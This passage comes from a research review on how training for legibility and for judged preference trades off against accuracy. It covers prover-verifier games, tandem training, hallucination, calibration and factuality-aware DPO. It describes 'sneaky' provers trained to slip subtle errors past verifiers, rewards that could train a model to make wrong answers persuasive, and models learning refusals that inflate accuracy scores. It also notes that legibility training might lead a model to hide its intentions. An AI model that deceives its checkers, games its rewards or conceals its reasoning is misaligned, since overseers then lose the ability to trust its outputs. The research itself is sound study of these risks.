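Over the rounds, the verifier learns to reject the tricks it has seen, so the sneaky prover needs subtler errors and the helpful prover has to satisfy a stricter verifier. In theory, the game should end by satisfying two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions match an equilibrium of the game if provers can be any function, but real models can only approximate the conditions.

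The prover's reward shows how accuracy can suffer. The researchers subtract the average verifier score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below average gets −1, right or wrong. A solution above average gets its centered score if its correctness fits the prover's role, and minus that score if it doesn't. For four invented solutions, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Centered verifier score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
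|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that convinces the verifier gets the highest reward, but a correct one that doesn't convince it gets less than a wrong one that the verifier accepts. The reward therefore discourages sound methods that a small model can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first, but training then progressed less steadily. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning any mathematics.

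### Checking solutions in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone. The prover began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those of the untrained prover. Their accuracy fell most where checking matters most, on problems the model could not reliably solve.

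In the prover–verifier game, the helpful prover became more accurate with each round, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as those of the untrained prover. The game thus preserved the model's original clarity but did not clearly improve it.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. The game still raised accuracy well above its starting level, so this 20-point tax is a forgone gain rather than a negative spillover. The same is true of the gap between chat training and mathematics training in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

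When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions weren't very legible. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate provers whose solutions were hard to check. Perhaps a tiny verifier can't follow the mathematics at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues don't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

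Another version of the experiment was closer to ordinary preference training. The prover was not assigned a helpful or sneaky role, and its only reward was the verifier's score. Retraining the verifier each round made it harder to exploit, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This finding about people's judgments and the finding that they became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors both come from a pilot study with design flaws.

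Two features of the setup suggest that the 20 points overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy. The helpful and sneaky provers shared the same weights, which may be why the helpful one's accuracy dropped at the end of each round. The prover also had no private space for working, so the verifier had to approve the same text the prover used to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues propose separating the prover's working from the text the verifier checks.

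### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee did this with two models. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7b-chat, purely for correctness. They then froze it and trained a second copy of the base model to translate the solver's solutions into checkable ones. The game is the same as before, except that the helpful role goes to a "faithful" translator, which has to keep the solver's answer whether or not it is right. The sneaky translator is given the true answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier was Qwen2-1.5B.

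On 1,024 grade-school problems, the base model scored 9.6% and the trained solver scored 57.0%. After translation, accuracy was 56.9%, or about one fewer problem solved. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

Accuracy after translation is a poor measure of whether the method works, because the translator is given the solver's answer and loses reward for changing it. It kept the answer in 99.8% of cases. The method is meant to make solutions easier to check, and there is little evidence that it does. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to fool the verifier. They did not test the translations on people, and they saw little improvement with a smaller verifier of half a billion parameters.

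The solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator then had to argue for a false conclusion. For wrong answers, the reward formula reverses the sign of the verifier's score, so a very convincing argument earns less than a mildly convincing one. But a below-average argument gets a flat −2. The standardized score can't exceed about 1.7 in groups of four translations, so even the most convincing argument for a wrong answer gets about −1.7 or higher, still more than a below-average one. As written, the reward could still train the translator to make the solver's errors persuasive.

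It is also unclear why the ordinary game did so badly. Kim and Lee suspect that part of the tax arose because the prover had to write a checkable solution straight away, without reasoning first. Their own method let the solver reason before the explanation was written, but it also used a separate model and gave the solver a whole training stage for correctness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. An ordinary game with private reasoning might close much of the 35-point gap without a translator.

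They also use "faithful" more narrowly than usual. A translation counts as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it reaches that answer through steps the solver never took.

### A reward for staying in one language

Readability can also mean something as simple as using one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained from a pretrained base using only rewards for correct answers and for a basic format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. In training R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward:

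number of words in the target language / total number of words in the reasoning.

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others, so if a correct answer is worth 1, writing a tenth of the reasoning in another language lowers the total reward by 0.1, a tenth as much as getting the answer wrong.

DeepSeek tested a reward for language consistency on a seven-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, consistency remained stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. Text entirely in English can still be impossible to follow, and the experiment did not measure whether people understood the reasoning better.

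DeepSeek made a larger change to the full-size model, R1. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned R1 on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. After this, R1 scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero, but its AIME score was lower than R1-Zero's, at 59.0, which DeepSeek blames on the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning with the language reward then raised AIME to 74.0, still below R1-Zero, while LiveCodeBench reached 63.5 against R1-Zero's 50.0. These differences can't be attributed to the language reward, because the models also started from different examples. After a final stage with mixed rewards, R1 scored 79.8 on AIME.

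Some evidence suggests that switching languages helps a model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that bilingual models were significantly less accurate when forced to reason in one language, and that RLVR is the training stage that causes them to start mixing languages. Restricting a model to one language after training may well reduce accuracy more than rewarding it for using one language during training, because the reward gives the model a chance to adapt.

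The loss in accuracy probably depends on the language too. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved 95% of the simplest logic puzzles in English and 45% in Arabic. Requiring it to reason in a language it handles badly could cause a far larger loss than DeepSeek's small one.

### Solutions that a weaker model can continue

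Tandem training tests whether a weaker model can take over a solution midway. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) pairs a "senior" model, which learns, with a frozen "junior". They write each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which model writes each word. The senior learns from the solutions that end with the right answer, so it has to write text that the junior can continue without ruining the solution, and nobody has to define readability in advance.

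In the main test, the senior was a version of Llama-2-7b fine-tuned on GSM8K, where it had learned to put calculations in a special bracket notation. The junior, an ordinary chat version, didn't use this notation. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's answers containing the brackets fell from 99% to zero. Its accuracy working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%, and declined further with more training.

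A control suggests that this loss was not a legibility tax. When West and colleagues used the same algorithm without the junior, accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, and the brackets remained. They think the algorithm caused the decline by discarding failed attempts, which shifted training toward easier problems.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger algorithm to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct for competition mathematics. The junior was a copy of the senior made before training. In the test with handoffs, the two alternated after each line of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over the benchmarks.

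| Training | Senior alone | With handoffs | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, best checkpoint | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% |
| RLVR, stopped at the same step as tandem | 53.1 | 50.6 | 95.2% |
| RLVR with a strong KL penalty toward the junior | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% |

Tandem training scored 0.7 points below the best RLVR checkpoint, a gap that could be chance because the standard errors are about two points. Training with a KL penalty lost much more. The penalty discourages every departure from the junior's wording, including useful ones, whereas tandem training discourages only those that make the joint solution fail.

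The evidence for readability is weaker than the evidence for accuracy. The junior is an earlier version of the senior, which makes it an especially favorable reader, and it may sometimes reach the answer by its own reasoning without understanding the senior's. Jiao and colleagues also measured how predictable the senior's words were to the junior. Tandem training did better on this measure than the best RLVR checkpoint but slightly worse than the RLVR checkpoint from the same step, so shorter training might explain its advantage over the best checkpoint. They did not test human readers.

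In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) applied a similar test to models that nobody had trained for it. They gave two small models the opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Across 12 strong models, they report a correlation of −0.39 between the strong models' accuracy and this measure of usefulness.

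The trade-off is less consistent than that figure suggests. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. In mathematics, small models also reported fewer nonexistent errors when checking the more useful reasoning. For science questions, this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

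Roytburg and colleagues also scored the reasoning with three reward models. Among correct solutions, the scores had almost no correlation with how useful the reasoning was to a weaker model. By the covariance formula, ordinary preference training with these reward models should do little to make a policy's reasoning more useful to a weaker model.

### When writing out the steps raises accuracy

Explaining can also help a model find the answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a hard calculation may need more than the model can do in the step that produces the answer. If the model first writes 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296, it needs only one addition to get 37 × 48 = 1,776. R1-Zero's AIME score rose as its reasoning grew much longer, although it was not rewarded for length.

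The benefit of writing out reasoning steps depends on putting them before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models with worked examples. Accuracy rose when the reasoning in the examples came first, but when it came after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

Developers can also reward each step of a solution. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the solution with 4 × 3 = 14 would earn full credit. A step-level, or process, reward would penalize both of its errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar final accuracy on GSM8K, but that getting the steps right as well needed step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

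*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that human feedback on individual steps improved final answers on harder problems. A reward model trained on about 800,000 step labels chose a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. But the paper used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so the policy had no chance to learn to exploit their errors, as it could have with reinforcement learning.

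*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did without step-level rewards because it found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and expected a learned step reward to be exploited. R1's results show that a model can become very accurate without such rewards. In Roytburg and colleagues' test, a reward model that scored individual steps did no better than the others at recognizing reasoning that helps a weaker model.

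Exploitation is less of a problem when a program can check the explanation. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether an image matches a description and, if not, to draw a box around the faulty region. A formula scored each box by its overlap with the correct one. Accuracy on a test of such judgments rose from 65.0% to 66.1% for one model and from 65.4% to 67.1% for another. Training with written explanations graded by a language model gave almost identical gains. Both gains are measured against the models before the extra training, so practice at the task may explain some of the improvement.

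They also found that rewarding verdicts and boxes as separate tasks worked better. In a combined reward, the box counts only when the verdict is right, so a model that often misjudges images learns little about where the faults are.

### Does the order of reasoning and explaining decide the sign?

A model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the answer can't change it. Rewarding such an explanation can affect accuracy only indirectly, by changing parameters the model also uses to produce answers. If the explanation is also the reasoning that leads to the answer, a reward for clarity can improve that reasoning or rule out steps the model needs. One might therefore expect training for legibility to reduce accuracy (a "legibility tax") only when the reward applies to the reasoning itself.

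Several results fit the idea that training for judged quality harms accuracy less when the judge doesn't score the reasoning. The loss of accuracy was large when Kirchner and colleagues' prover had to reason in the text that the verifier scored, and almost zero when Kim and Lee's solver finished before the translator began. In Nemotron-Cascade, where preference training raised accuracy, the reward model received only the final answer. DeepSeek likewise applied its helpfulness reward only to R1's closing summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

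But order can't be the whole explanation. The language-consistency reward applies directly to the reasoning, yet it reduced correctness only slightly. Tandem training interferes with the reasoning at every word, with no detectable loss of correctness. More plausibly, the damage depends on how much useful reasoning a requirement rules out. Dropping a bracket notation rules out very little, whereas having to convince a verifier a thousandth of the model's size may rule out a lot. Explaining afterward protects the answer even when the requirement is severe, so order seems to limit the loss more than it determines whether correctness rises or falls.

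A fair test would compare the ordinary prover–verifier game with and without private reasoning, using the same models and amount of training. Kim and Lee list adding such reasoning as future work.

An explanation that is separate from the reasoning no longer has to be faithful to it. In mathematics this may not matter, since a valid proof is valid however the model found the answer. It matters more to someone who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment or deleted a file. That person would have to read the original reasoning, which a translator does not make clearer. But Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the reasoning itself to be legible could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

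## Factual accuracy, detail and confidence

An explanation can be easy to follow and still contain invented facts. Researchers call plausible false statements hallucinations, and many suspect that preference training encourages them, because judges tend to like detailed and confident answers. The evidence is mixed, partly because training can improve one measure of factuality while worsening another.

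### Counting claims

The most common measure of factual accuracy is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. FActScore, a standard tool, uses language models to split an answer into short factual claims and check each one against Wikipedia. Researchers often report the numbers of true and false claims as well. They also need to know how often the model declines to answer, since a model can avoid false claims by never answering.

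Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it is always wrong and reports 0% confidence. A model that is always right but reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration.

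Suppose one biography makes ten claims, of which eight are true. Another makes only four of those ten claims, all of them true.

| Measure | Ten claims | Four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 100% |
| True claims | 8 | 4 |
| False claims | 2 | 0 |
| One point only if every claim is true | 0 | 1 |
| Judge who gives a point per claim and checks nothing | 10 | 4 |
| Judge who finds every false claim and deducts three points for it | 2 | 4 |

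The long biography adds four true claims and two false ones. If a judge gives one point for each true claim and finds every error, the judge should prefer the short biography only when the deduction for each false claim exceeds two points. If the judge finds only half the errors and gives a point for each one missed, the deduction must exceed five points. A judge can therefore care a lot about accuracy and still reward the longer answer. When training makes answers longer, the precision of the added claims (67% here) is often more informative than the precision of the whole answer.

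### From a taste for detail to invented facts

The case against preference training is that it rewards models for inventing details, because judges like detail and confidence and models often lack the information people ask for. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this argument forcefully and claims that raters penalize refusals and admissions of uncertainty, but it doesn't measure the effect.

The preference for detail is well supported, since length had the largest weight of any style feature in Chatbot Arena votes. There is less evidence of a preference for confidence. Fein and colleagues found that some reward models are biased against hedged answers, and *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) cites 2024 research that found reward models biased toward highly confident answers.

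The second premise has a theoretical basis. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of its answers about birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

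But a model often has some information about which of its claims are doubtful, so it doesn't have to fabricate when it lacks knowledge. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned each claim in a response into a question and had a model answer it 20 times. They then trained models to prefer responses whose claims stayed consistent across the repeated answers, which reduced false claims without any outside source of facts.

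Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the conclusion directly in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people, then applied DPO to pairs of the model's own answers. The fine-tuned model ranked these answers by how well they followed instructions, so the experiment reflects a model's preferences rather than a person's. The table shows the average number of claims per biography across 183 biographies, and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's responses to ordinary requests over those from the standard DPO model. The last three rows include remedies described below.

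| Training | True claims | False claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Then DPO for helpfulness (standard) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Then DPO for factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Then DPO for both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning, then DPO for both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

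Standard DPO added 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones to the average biography, so only 30% of the added claims were true, which fits the fabrication argument. On 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval, however, the same training added an average of 6.2 true claims and 5.6 false ones, and precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%.

On a third set of 141 questions, whether precision rose or fell depends on how one averages it. DPO added 6.9 true claims and 1.0 false claims per answer, yet precision fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. Lin and colleagues averaged the precision of individual answers, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one. If one pools all the claims instead, precision rises from about 45% to 51%.

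The effect on accuracy seems to depend heavily on how well the model knows the subject. Tian and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with their own fine-tuned version of the same base model. In short biographies of well-known people, the chat model made more true claims (19.0 against 12.2) with slightly higher precision (75% against 70%). In Lin and colleagues' biographies, which included more obscure people, the 70-billion-parameter chat model's precision was only 33%, well below that of their fine-tuned model. Neither comparison isolates preference training, because Meta also used different fine-tuning data. But one of Lin and colleagues' examples fits the same explanation. After standard DPO, their model wrote detailed biographies of both the little-known Marianne McAndrew and the better-known Ji Sung, but the first had many errors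 while the second was mostly correct.

Training can produce fabrication even without a preference for confident style, and the source of the preferred answers can matter as much as the accuracy of the ranking. In a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues took the preferred biographies from a copy of the model that could look facts up and the rejected ones from a copy that could not. The preferred biographies were more accurate, averaging 55% precision against 39%. DPO on these pairs nevertheless lowered the model's precision from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. Presumably the model learned to include as much specific detail as the preferred biographies without learning the facts behind it. When the model instead trained on its own biographies, ranked by a fact checker, precision rose to 41.6%.

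Preference training can also remove falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues note that RLHF and DPO have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores also rose in both of Zhu and colleagues' models, though one of them lost accuracy on word problems. Judges may recognize a misconception as false, unlike an invented detail about an obscure person.

### Lost calibration

The best-known evidence on confidence is OpenAI's plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the final model's matched much less closely. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that instruction tuning and RLHF generally damage calibration, even when accuracy improves. It adds that instruction-tuned models are more confident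 in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

A preference for confident writing might seem to explain this, but a reward for correct answers is enough. Suppose a question has two options and the available evidence makes A right 70% of the time. If the model gives A with probability p, the pretraining loss is lowest when

0.7 · log p + 0.3 · log(1 − p)

is highest, which happens at p = 0.7. Pretraining therefore favors calibrated probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

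0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

which keeps rising until p = 1. Moving p from 0.7 to 1 raises accuracy from 58% to 70%, but the model now gives A with complete confidence and is still wrong 30% of the time. A KL penalty would stop p short of 1.

Two experiments without human preferences fit this account. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning gave a small Qwen3 model well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answers were the correct labels and the rejected ones were random wrong labels or empty text. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with a verifier raised the model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. The loss of calibration in GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that raters prefer confidence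 to truth. It also concerns probabilities inside the model, which most users never see.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading correctness also encourages models to make up answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

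The exception, WildBench, measures judged quality, and it may not favor honesty either. Under its instructions, a judge gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors. The judge could therefore score "I don't know" below a partly invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

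p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 0.5 an error costs one point, and at 0.9 it costs nine. This makes declining the best choice whenever the model's confidence is below the target. Their paper has no training experiment, so it doesn't show how much a change in grading would reduce fabrication in practice.

### Training on fact checks

Several teams have replaced or supplemented the judge's preferences with a check of the facts. Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, measured the share of claims in each that were true, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the more accurate answers. In biographies by Llama-2 7B, the average number of true claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and the number of false ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Answers to medical questions improved less, from 64% to 78% of claims true. Human raters who checked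 Llama-1 biographies also found that accuracy rose, from 58% to 85%, so the training had not merely exploited the automatic checker.

When the ranking came from the model's own consistency instead of Wikipedia, false claims in the Llama-2 biographies fell almost as far, to 2.1, but true claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. Both methods made the writing plainer. GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained model as less conversational than the fine-tuned one in 31 of 40 comparisons with Llama-1 and 21 of 32 with Llama-2, although the second result could be due to chance. Tian and colleagues checked that the claims in medical answers were relevant but didn't measure whether people found the answers helpful, so any loss in judged quality is unknown.

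Lin and colleagues found that using DPO for factuality alone made their model less helpful, and its answers won only 40.8% of comparisons with those of a model trained with standard DPO. Their full method avoids this loss by treating factual and other requests differently. For factual requests, they fine-tuned the model on its own pretrained answers, so that it would not learn to state unfamiliar facts, and added DPO pairs ranked by a fact checker. For other requests, they kept the human-written answers and the usual preferences.

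The resulting model made more true claims and fewer false ones than one trained with standard DPO, and it won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie on 805 prompts. But the GPT-4 judge had no fact checker and may have given credit for false details, so the tie could hide an improvement for users who depend on the facts. The method also depends on reliably identifying factual requests. When Lin and colleagues applied the factual DPO pairs to every request, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

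### Reordering preference pairs

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, correct the preferences directly. Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer in a preference pair as factual or not. If the preferred answer contains fabrication and the rejected one doesn't, it swaps them. It also changes the DPO loss to

loss = −log σ( β · (m − λΔ) ),

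where m is how much further training has widened the log-likelihood gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Δ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise.

The team used λ = 100, which keeps the training signal strong for much longer. With β = 0.1 and a gap of 30, an ordinary pair has about 5% of its maximum influence on the next update, while a pair with Δ = 1 still has more than 99%. In effect, the method prioritizes factual differences over everything else a judge might like.

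The team trained on 45,000 pairs built from a public preference dataset, with deliberately corrupted answers added. GPT-4o-mini supplied the factuality labels and also scored the trained models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on the team's own test set and on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Hallucination rate, own test | Helpfulness, own test | Hallucination rate, AlpacaEval | Helpfulness, AlpacaEval |
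|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.424 | 4.76 | 0.017 | 8.21 |
| Standard DPO | 0.302 | 5.92 | 0.020 | 8.21 |
| F-DPO | 0.084 | 7.07 | 0.030 | 8.00 |

The main result is a fivefold reduction in hallucination on the team's own test, but on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval, both hallucination and helpfulness got slightly worse. The AlpacaEval changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the model had little room to improve on that test.

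The scores also depend heavily on one judge, GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the training data and graded both factuality and helpfulness (how direct, clear, complete and useful an answer was). Its factuality scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but they did not measure factuality alone. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with a request for help breaking an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused. Some of the reduction in "hallucination" may therefore be an increase in refusals. TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions don't have this problem. On the version with one correct option, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

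The experiment also tests whether judges' preferences for false answers do harm. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models, though by less than a point in one. Chaduvula and colleagues also ran standard DPO on four of those five after swapping the misordered pairs, and the hallucination rate ended below its starting level in three models and almost exactly at it in the fourth. This is good evidence that the misordered pairs caused the increase. The experiment may not show how much harm ordinary preference data do, because the team adjusted the mix of factual and false answers before reordering the pairs.

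### Saying less to avoid errors

A model can also become more precise by leaving things out. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B to give both short and long factual answers. A correct short answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so declining was better only when the chance of being right was below 10%. A long answer earned 1 point only if a judge model could support every claim with reference documents. The reward also deducted up to 0.2 points for giving little information.

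This deduction was too small to prevent the loss of detail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with twenty claims has a 36% chance of being entirely right, and one with five claims has a 77% chance. Even after the full deduction of 0.2, the five-claim answer has an expected reward of 0.57, compared with 0.36 for the twenty-claim answer.

The models did learn to write less. The table shows the version of Qwen3-4B that also had to summarize its reasoning for the judge. LongFact contains open questions about many subjects, and FACTS Grounding contains questions about supplied documents. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by precision.

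| Test | Claims per answer | Precision | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On LongFact, the average answer lost about six true claims and two false ones. The biographies were mostly wrong to begin with, so shortening them did much less harm, and the number of true claims rose. That increase may not be reliable, because a second version, which had no summary for the judge to check, ended with only 2.7 true claims per biography.

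Refusals can also inflate accuracy scores. Qwen3-4B learned to decline about 30% of the biography requests, and the scoring counts an answer without claims as entirely correct. The share of entirely correct biographies rose from 5% to 44%, but most of the 44% must have been refusals. By contrast, training clearly improved performance on short trivia questions. Right answers rose from 34% to 45%, wrong answers fell from 66% to 29%, and the model declined most of the remaining questions.

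On trivia questions, MiMo learned to decline faster than it learned to answer correctly. Its share of wrong answers dropped within about 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only afterward. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues told the model in half the training prompts to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it without that instruction, it never declined an unanswerable question.

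The researchers tried two stronger rewards for detail. The first was given when a judge rated the model's answer more informative than the original model's, but this hardly changed the number of claims. They suspect the judge rated the original answers poorly because they contained so many errors. The second reward was based on the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests. The researchers measured the amount of information but not helpfulness, so their results don't show whether users would prefer the shorter answers.

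*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a more selective approach by having the model attach a confidence to each claim. The two answers in each training preference pair contain the same claims and differ only in the confidence attached to them, so the preference can't favor a longer or shorter answer. A program can then remove claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. This still removes some true claims, but the user or developer can decide how many to give up.

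### Fabrication in reasoning models

Training for correctness can also make a model less factual outside the tasks it was trained on. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared models with and without extensive reasoning training. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-V3 answered truthfully 53.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did so 45.2% of the time. On HaluEval, where a model has to tell which of two answers is factual, V3's accuracy was 70.6% and R1's was 51.8%. A manual review of 200 questions that only R1 got wrong traced most of the errors to faulty steps in its reasoning.

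By contrast, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on the same tests (62.4% and 70.2%, compared with 59.0% and 62.6%). Li and Ng's results therefore don't support their general conclusion that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases hallucination. The smaller reasoning models did far worse than their ordinary counterparts, but most of them were trained to imitate R1's answers rather than through reinforcement learning. One scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing should give 50%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer.

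Li and Ng offer three theoretical causes. Learning is unstable when correct answers are rare, a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded ones, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal to change. The third cause explains why training might leave an error in place, but not why it would create one. The second is hard to reconcile with *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, which measured growing confidence during verifier training. Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a model learns to guess when it gets no credit for declining to answer. Wang and colleagues' trivia results are consistent with this, because wrong answers became much rarer when the reward gave even slight credit for declining.

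Li and Ng's remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. A verifier compares each sentence with supplied evidence, and training encourages supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% and its MATH500 score from 35.7% to 75.5%. Most of the training problems were mathematical, so the gain in mathematics can't all be attributed to the fact checks. Wang and colleagues had less success when they rewarded the factuality of the full reasoning. Results improved on FACTS Grounding but got worse on LongFact, perhaps because the judge counted tentative steps as false claims even when the model later corrected them.

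More recent evidence suggests that users still get little warning of models' errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, though models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). These rates imply that about 44% of all answers, and 40% of unhedged answers, were wrong. The study didn't test models before preference or correctness training, so it doesn't show whether either kind of training caused the problem.

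## Code people prefer and code that passes tests

A computer can run a program, so errors in code are easier to catch than errors in a biography. But tests cover only part of what people want from code. Here are an untidy and a tidy version of a Python function that counts the different numbers in a comma-separated list:

```python
# Untidy
def count_distinct(s):
    l = eval("[" + s + "]"); r = []
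    for x in l:
        if x not in r: r = r + [x]
    return len(r)

# Tidy
def count_distinct(text: str) -> int:
    """Count the different integers in a comma-separated list."""
    return len({int(part) for part in text.split(",")})
```

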